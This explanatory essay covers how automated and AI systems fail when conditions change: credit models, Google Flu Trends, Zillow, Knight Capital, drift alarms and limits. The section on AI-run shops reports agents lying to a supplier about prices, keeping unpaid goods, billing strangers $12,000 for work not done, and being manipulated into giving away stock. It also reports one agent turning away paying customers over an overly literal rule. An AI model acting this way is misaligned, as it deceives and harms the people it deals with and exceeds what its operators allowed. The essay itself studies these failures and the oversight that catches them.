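Among 1,000 borrowers who score 0.20, the lender expects 200 defaults and a profit of $200,000. It gets about 491 defaults and loses about $964,000. If each borrower had an independent 20% chance of default, the number of defaults would usually fall within about 25 of 200, so a reserve sized for that variation would be far too small to cover the loss.

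*Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) tracked seven models in American veterans' hospitals for nine years. All seven continued to rank patients well by risk, but they increasingly overestimated that risk, largely because kidney injuries had become less common. The errors grew for the regression models and stayed small for two machine-learning methods, so theAI's accuracy depended on the type of model as well as the change in patients.

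If only the base rate has changed, a firm can correct the scores with the formula above, without retraining. It may not have to wait for outcomes either, because Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker showed in 2002 how to estimate a new base rate from the scores alone. A larger share of defaulters would raise the average score. But this fails if people who look reliable start to default. When a factory closes a month after its workers borrowed, their applications look the same as before, and the lender finds out only from the missed payments.

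### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. A faster estimate was valuable because official figures from the CDC, the US public health agency, arrived a week or two late.

Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and Google revised it. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 it estimated more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC did.

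The causes are still disputed. Lazer and colleagues thought Google had chosen its search terms badly, since it had looked through 50 million terms for ones that fit a set of only 1,152 data points. Some would match by coincidence, or because they were popular every winter. They also suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had led more people to look up flu treatments. Google's researchers blamed heavy news coverage, which could have prompted healthy people to search about flu. Outsiders could not settle the question because Google had not published the terms.

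The searches still contained useful information. Lazer and colleagues compared three ways to estimate the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google's estimates were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, while a simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures was off by 0.31. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. Google could therefore have avoided much of the error by regularly correcting its model against official figures, which were available within two weeks.

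### Retail and investment models in early 2020

The pandemic changed shopping faster than almost any event in the data used to train retailers' software. Heaven (2020), in *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, reported that in less than a week, products such as face masks and hand sanitiser filled Amazon's top ten search terms in several countries. A company that supplied sauces to Indian retailers had to get help with its automated stock system when bulk orders made its forecasts useless. An investment firm had trouble because its software based daily recommendations on the mood of news articles, and nearly all the news had turned gloomy.

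A temporary shock can also cause errors after conditions return to normal. If a supermarket's software treats the panic buying of March 2020 as a normal seasonal peak, it will order far too much toilet paper the following March unless someone marks those weeks as exceptional.

Hedge funds that trade by computer had mixed results in 2020. One fund that Renaissance Technologies ran for outside investors reportedly lost about a fifth of its value. The firm told clients that the fund had too little protection when markets fell in March and too much when they recovered, because its models had overcompensated. Yet Renaissance's Medallion fund, which is open mainly to employees and trades much more rapidly, reportedly gained 76% before fees. The two funds differ in other ways, but the contrast is a good reason not to blame automation itself for the loss.

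Most banks did not report trouble either. In a small Bank of England survey in 2020, about 35% said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. Some of the others may not have known yet, because government support and payment holidays delayed many defaults.

### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. Algorithms estimated what each house would sell for some months later. The process was only partly automated, since employees inspected houses and analysts worked on the prices. In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. In November it announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff. It reduced the stated value of the houses it held by $304 million, or about $31,000 each, and the division lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

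Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting, telling investors that house prices had been far less predictable than the company had expected. American prices were still rising that autumn, but the slowdown was enough to hurt a business with thin margins. If Zillow paid $400,000 for a house and expected its price to rise by 6%, a rise of only 1% would bring in $20,000 less revenue than planned.

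Forecast errors are also more expensive when a company buys houses, much as they are in ad auctions, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose half of a company's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If owners accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, three-quarters of the houses it buys will be overpriced, and it will overpay by an average of $10,000 per house even though its valuations are right on average.

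Zillow's managers seem to have made matters worse. Early in 2021 the company was offering too little and buying too few houses. The Wall Street Journal and Business Insider reported that it responded with Project Ketchup, in which it raised its offers, sped up purchases and restricted analysts' ability to change the algorithm's prices. Shareholders who sued the company alleged that it had added extra amounts to the algorithm's figures.

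The experience of Opendoor, Zillow's main rival, suggests that both the model and management contributed to Zillow's losses. Opendoor bought about 15,000 houses in the same quarter without a comparable write-down, so automated pricing did not make Zillow's losses inevitable. But when the housing market turned in 2022, Opendoor wrote down $573 million in a single quarter. No public evidence shows how much of Zillow's loss came from each cause. Most likely, forecast errors made each house unprofitable, and management's targets led Zillow to buy so many.

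### Models that age without a shock

A model can also get worse without abrupt changes in the data. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard kinds of model on 32 data sets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, leaving out data with abrupt changes. Each model learned from one year of records and made predictions for later dates. The researchers repeated this 20,000 times for each combination of model and data, with random starting dates, and compared the squared error at each model age with the error at the start.

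Accuracy declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations, but that figure doesn't measure how serious the declines were. If a model explains 90% of the variation in an outcome and its squared error doubles, it still explains 80%. A model that started at 70% would fall to 40%, which is a much bigger problem for anyone who relies on it.

Some models stayed accurate for years. On the same weather data, a neural network predicted well for about a year and then became much less accurate, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, so a manager who tracked only the average error would have missed the problem.

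A model that doesn't change can make larger errors on average only if the cases it receives have changed in some way, so Vela and colleagues go too far in arguing that model ageing is separate from changes in the data. Their results are better evidence that a harmful change can be too subtle to show up in a graph of the outcome. For example, a store's jacket sales could look normal even though its software predicts them badly.

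### How far retraining helps

A firm that retrains its software every night needn't care whether a model would last three years. Many forecasting programs update themselves continually by moving each forecast part of the way towards the latest sales:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (actual sales − old forecast).

Suppose weekly sales of a jacket fall suddenly from 100 to 40. After six weeks, the forecast will be about 7 jackets too high if α is 0.3 and about 32 too high if α is 0.1. But a higher α also makes the forecast react more to random variation. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 20 jackets, chance gives the forecast a standard deviation of about 8 jackets when α is 0.3 and 5 when it is 0.1. The best α depends on how often demand really changes, which the store can only estimate.

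Developers must also choose how much history to train on. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors varied much more with the seasons. A longer history covers more seasons but includes more outdated data. Vela and colleagues add that automatic retraining needs a reliable way to tell when to retrain, and constant access to recent true outcomes. Those outcomes may take years to arrive for a mortgage lender, compared with days for an online shop.

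Training a system on wider data before conditions change can help. Geirhos and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested models and 90 people on images turned into sketches or otherwise distorted. Earlier models had done much worse than people on such images. The best newer models, some of which were trained on hundreds of millions of images, did better than people on most of the tests, although people saw each image for only a fraction of a second. Wider training data makes fewer inputs unfamiliar, but a lender could not use it to predict that a factory will close next month.

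### Whether people cope better

The case for keeping a person in charge under changing conditions assumes that people notice and adapt, and in some tests they do. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar and colleagues (2020) had five trained people sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The people were equally accurate on a standard test set and a newly collected one, while every model did worse on the new pictures. Together with the results on distorted images a year later, this suggests that people had an advantage in recognising familiar objects in unfamiliar pictures, and that better models removed much of it.

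Recessions are hard to predict. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined 153 recessions in 63 countries. In April of the year before each recession, the average private forecast predicted only five of the 153.

People also misjudge how quickly to change their minds. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, asked people to forecast sales in computer-generated markets, some more stable than others. Participants reacted too strongly to recent sales when demand was stable (their α in the formula above was too high) and too weakly when it was changing (their α was too low). A planner with this habit would make needless changes in normal years and respond too slowly when conditions changed, which is when she would be most needed.

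In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) compared AI alone with people who had its advice, on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. On familiar cases, people with advice generally did worse than the AI alone. The gap tended to be smaller on unfamiliar cases, where the AI was less accurate. Adding a person therefore reduced accuracy less when conditions had changed, but this does not mean that people improved on the AI's decisions. The tasks included predicting whether defendants would reoffend, which is very different from ordering stock, and direct comparisons in real businesses are scarce.

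As with demand forecasts, people are most useful when they know something that isn't in the data yet, such as news of a factory closure. AI agents can now read the news too, which raises the question of how they cope when they run a business themselves.

### AI agents that run shops

A language model can read an email saying that a supplier has closed and look for another supplier without being retrained. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

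Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes better results with newer models. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second AI agent that acted as its manager helped much less. It used the same underlying model and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

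The agents handled honest customers well and dishonest ones badly. They were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which US law has banned since 1958, until an employee told them it was illegal. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated one of the machines into giving away its whole stock. A new group of customers with different motives is a distribution shift for a shopkeeper, and a person who knew the customers were joking would have coped easily. The agent also had to check with a human before every purchase, so it was not fully autonomous.

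Those models are now old. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, customers demand refunds, and sales vary with the season and weather. GPT-6 Astra leads the published table with an average final balance of $15,515, and the best score has been rising by about $820 a month. The designers calculate that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, so even the best model could do much better. The best models work at a steady rate all year and find good prices, which suggests that the expected kinds of disruption no longer make them fail.

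In another version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can start price wars. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models in both versions.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance with competitors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
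| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three still made a good profit. Some of the drop is unavoidable when competitors share the same customers, so the drop doesn't measure how badly the agents adapted. Upgrading the model can also be a risky change, since Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5.

An owner who looked only at profit would not have noticed how the agents dealt with problems. In one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old distributor had closed, and listed prices it claimed to have been paying, which were about 21% below the real ones. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, so a high score doesn't require such behaviour.

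### From simulated shops to real ones

Agents have done much worse with real customers. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of hiring and ordering. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged permits and electricity competently but ordered bread erratically and bought 3,000 rubber gloves. A member of Andon's staff suspected that it forgot old orders once they no longer fitted in the text it could process at one time. By May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still unprofitable in November. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days running the AI cost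 at least as much as the café took in.

The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used the strongest public models. Three models each invented and ran five online businesses with real money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website, and the agents had to work without human help for 77 hours from November 30 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

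| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it was the least active. It spent little on advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 found buyers for products such as same-day funeral programmes, but spent more on ads than the sales were worth. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with a typical 4% for human-run businesses.

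Three days is too short to judge a new business, and no people attempted the same task for comparison. The test also provides little evidence about slow changes over months. But the gap between a profitable simulated year and 15 real losses is informative, because moving from simulation to reality is itself a distribution shift. In the simulator, customers come to the machine by design, but a new website has to attract its first customers.

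An agent can also adapt to an obstacle in a harmful way. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave each of seven models $300 and a computer for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked it, so it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices at once. The agent had coped with a change in conditions in the narrow sense that it found another way to pursue its goal, so limiting what agents may do can matter more than their ability to adapt.

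### Speed, delay and commitment

Change does most damage when it is sudden, when the firm learns slowly that its decisions are wrong, and when each decision commits a lot of money. A rough formula combines them:

loss before correction = extra loss per decision × number of decisions before correction.

The table applies it to earlier examples. The first three rows use invented figures, and the last uses Zillow's.

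| System | Extra loss per decision | Decisions before correction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product ranking, corrected after two days | 1 cent | 550,000 | $5,500 |
| Season's jacket order, 65 left unsold | $975 | 1 | $975 |
| Lender in a recession, ten loans a day for six months | $1,164 | 1,800 | $2.1 million |
| Zillow's house purchases | about $31,000 | about 9,800 | $304 million |

The ranking software makes by far the most decisions, but each mistake costs little, and evidence of it arrives quickly. The lender's loss is nearly 400 times as large. If defaults rose over five years instead of two months, ordinary retraining would correct much of the error along the way. Human approval would help the lender only if its loan officers learned of the recession before it appeared in the software's data, or gave it more weight than the software did.

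A firm that can't get feedback faster can still make smaller commitments. Suppose the clothing store orders 60 jackets and decides on the rest after two weeks of sales, paying $5 more for each jacket it orders later. If it ends up needing all 125, waiting costs it $325. If demand collapses to 60, it avoids $975 in losses on unsold jackets. Splitting the order is worth the extra cost if the store thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance of a collapse. Zillow could likewise have bought a few hundred houses at its new, higher prices and waited to see what they sold for, although it would have missed its growth targets.

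## Who notices when an autonomous system goes wrong

The loss from a failing system keeps growing until something stops it. This can be an employee watching the results, an alarm triggered by unusual data, or a preset limit, such as a cap on spending. A limit usually acts first because nobody has to work out what went wrong before it takes effect, but it doesn't stop failures too small to reach it.

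### A cold spring and a missed server

Michael Ross, who co-wrote the 2021 article on "decisions about decisions", describes a fashion retailer's markdown software in VentureBeat's *AI in retail has to be semi-automated*. The software worked well for a few weeks. Then cold weather made swimwear sell more slowly than expected in the first three weeks of its season, and the software marked all of it down to clear the stock. The retailer lost millions of dollars in margin and had no swimwear left. Ross argues that a human merchandiser would have recognised the cause. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check the story because Ross doesn't name the retailer.

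Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had only minutes to intervene when its order system ran out of control on August 1, 2012. The malfunction lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million, or roughly $170,000 a second. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. The old code did not register when the market had filled an order, so it kept sending more and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

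Knight Capital had warning emails, staff monitoring its trades and a position limit, but none of these stopped the unwanted trading. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up. Their monitoring screen showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders.

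Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unintended positions. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic halt at that point would have kept the loss to around $140,000, assuming losses were proportional to position size. Instead, staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run the old code too.

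### Why people are poor monitors

Long before either failure, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper looked mainly at industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left operators to watch for faults. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 onwards showing that even highly motivated people cannot stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not reliably solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

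Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the clothing store's pricing software responds to falling demand with a series of small discounts. A merchandiser who watches only the number of jackets sold will see nothing wrong while the profit on each one disappears. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Reliable systems make monitoring harder. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. Even with unreliable automation, they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 people drove repeatedly with a partially automated system that worked well until it failed at the end of the last drive. Nineteen intervened only after they had passed a speed limit sign and were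 speeding, and two hit an obstacle.

People have similar trouble supervising AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

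The code received at least one extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, but the checking was often too general, such as rerunning the example provided. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should have been zero.

Seeing the agent fail made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. Participants also did better in the second half of the experiment (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing their earlier results. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but the result suggests that a firm should tell its monitors what they missed.

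### Losing the skill to step in

A person monitoring a system may notice a fault and still be unable to take over. Bainbridge pointed out that operators get out of practice when they only watch, and that they usually have to take over when something is wrong and the work is harder than normal. They also lack an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for it. Researchers call this loss of skill and awareness the out-of-the-loop problem.

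The evidence that AI erodes professional skills is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies performed by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months after. But the study was not randomised, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

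Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no clear loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors they followed through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. This is only partly reassuring, because a person monitoring a system in daily use who has to take over from it is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

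Randomised experiments show that people can perform worse on their own shortly after using an AI assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gave people fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that had the answers, then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it got 71% right, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. An earlier experiment found a larger gap (57% against 74%), but its rules for excluding participants probably removed more of the weaker ones from the unaided group. Each session lasted about 15 minutes, so these results provide little evidence about skills that professionals have built up over years.

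Skill loss matters less if the monitor only has to stop the system, not take over its work. A merchandiser needs little practice to switch off the software that sets markdowns, but she would need a lot to price 4,000 products by hand that afternoon.

### Comparing new data with old

An automatic alarm can compare the data a system receives now with the data it learned from. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The software sorts cases into groups, such as age bands, and calculates

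PSI = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

Suppose half of the clothing store's shoppers used to be under 35, and now 70% are. The younger group contributes 0.2 × ln(1.4) = 0.07 and the older group contributes −0.2 × ln(0.6) = 0.10, so the index is 0.17. Financial firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant change (Solozobov, 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*). If the younger share rose to 75%, the index would be 0.27 and the alarm would go off.

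This method can detect a change within a day because it does not require waiting for outcomes. But the change may be harmless, as the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes.

Alarms that compare inputs also miss concept drift if the inputs still look normal. Solozobov introduced artificial changes into a set of about 590,000 card transactions. The alarms detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the relation between the inputs and fraud. Fraudsters can exploit this by making their purchases look like everyone else's.

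In the swimwear case, an alarm on sales would probably have gone off, but it would only have alerted staff to low sales, which the software had already acted on. Someone still had to connect the low sales with the weather.

### Testing whether errors have risen

A more direct alarm counts mistakes. Suppose a system has been right 90% of the time, and the firm wants to know if accuracy falls to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of outcomes it needs is

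*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 252.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The firm would collect about 250 outcomes, expect 25 errors, and raise the alarm if it found 33 or more. Smaller falls take much longer to detect.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 69 |
| 85% | 252 |
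| 88% | about 1,470 |

Waiting for outcomes can cost far more than collecting enough of them to detect a problem. Suppose software decides 100 refund requests a day, and the store learns 30 days later which decisions were wrong. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the software makes five extra errors a day. Detecting the drop takes two and a half days' worth of decisions, which adds about 12 errors, but the 30-day delay adds another 150. At $50 per error, the delay costs $7,500 and collecting the decisions costs about $625.

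An alarm that monitors a model's accuracy may be useless when outcomes take a long time to arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested such an alarm on a simulated mental health model. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after performance fell, but with realistic delays of months or years it never went off during the simulation.

The store could shorten its delay by investigating 250 recent refund requests straight away. At $5 each, that would cost $1,250, although the store would also have to pay for audits in months when nothing was wrong. A mortgage lender can't do this, because no investigation can establish today whether a borrower will repay.

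Some firms instead estimate accuracy from the software's confidence scores. If its average confidence is 90%, they assume about 90% of its decisions are right. Solozobov warns this works only while the software is calibrated. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the estimate tends to be too high.

### False alarms

If a retailer runs such a test every day on 50 measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get an average of two and a half false alarms a day. If a real fault appears once every 100 days, staff will see 250 false alarms for each real one and will probably start ignoring the alarms. A stricter test with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm would produce an average of one every 20 days, but it would need about 600 outcomes, instead of 250, to detect the fall from 90% to 85%.

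Singh (2026) measured the same trade-off for alarms that compare inputs in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*. Singh drew daily batches of records from one unchanging data set for 30 simulated days, so every alarm was false. The PSI alarm went off on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and never with 300 or more. Fifty records spread over ten groups leave about five in each, so chance alone can change each group's share considerably.

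Another of the five methods Singh tested rarely gave false alarms, but it also missed nearly every real change, even when people's recorded ages shifted by 20 years. The best of the five, a standard statistical test called Kolmogorov–Smirnov, gave few false alarms and detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days.

### Limits that need no diagnosis

A firm can also decide in advance what its software may never do, or may do only with approval. Suppose the swimwear retailer had 10,000 swimsuits that would each earn $30 at full price but only $5 after a markdown. If it could have sold them all at full price later, clearing them early cost it $250,000. Now suppose a rule lets the software mark down no more than a tenth of the stock each week without a merchandiser's approval, regardless of the weather. Even if she took two weeks to notice, the loss would be 2,000 × $25 = $50,000.

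Gradual rollout limits the damage from new software in the same way. If a retailer tries new markdown software in 5% of its shops, a fault that would cost the whole chain $1 million a week costs about $50,000 a week. The retailer could also compare those shops with the others, which would have had the same cold weeks, to see whether the new markdowns were earning more than its old rules. Knight had installed its new code in stages too, but nobody checked that it had reached every server.

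When a system halts automatically, a fallback needs to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, as it is for a shop but not for an aircraft in flight. A shop can leave its prices unchanged for a day or repeat last week's order. Staff should test this fallback before they need it, because Knight made things worse when it tried to go back to its earlier code.

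Limits also block good decisions. If the season really had been weak, the cap on markdowns would have left the retailer with unsold swimwear. Halting the software is worthwhile only if it prevents real failures often enough. If stopping it for a day costs $2,000 in lost sales and a failure would cost $500,000, halts pay for themselves as long as at least one in 250 prevents a failure.

A cap on spending or price cannot stop harm that stays below it. For example, software that recommends a slightly overpriced jacket to every shopper may never reach the cap, however much shoppers lose in total.

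| | How soon it can act | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human monitor | Minutes to weeks | Wages, even when nothing is wrong | Rare, gradual or well-hidden faults |
| Alarm on inputs | Often the same day | Investigating harmless changes | The same inputs leading to new outcomes |
| Alarm on errors | After outcomes arrive and enough have accumulated | Collecting outcomes and checking false alarms | Small falls, and errors that leave no record |
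| Preset limit | Less than a second, once the system reaches it | Good decisions that it blocks | Harm that stays below the limit |

Ross would choose the amount of human involvement partly by a decision's "blast radius", meaning how bad the worst outcome could be. That is sensible for a markdown that takes days to do its damage. But a system that can lose $170,000 a second needs a limit that stops it before people investigate.

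### What firms use

AI agents still depend heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The developers of 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation.

Large cloud companies rely more on automatic alarms. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. The AI services also had a higher rate of false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Many of their monitors were adapted from other kinds of service, and it was often users who reported that a model was giving bad answers. Nearly half of the AI services were still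 in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since. Engineers also favoured quick remedies, such as returning to an earlier version, over first finding and correcting the fault.

In finance, Solozobov describes PSI thresholds as common and says that large payment processors routinely run new models alongside the old ones before relying on them. American law also requires brokers to have automatic limits. The rule already applied to Knight in 2012, and Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the system that failed. It paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

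There is little public data on how many retailers cap the markdowns or orders their software can make. The EY survey suggests that many firms may not even be able to stop an AI agent immediately.
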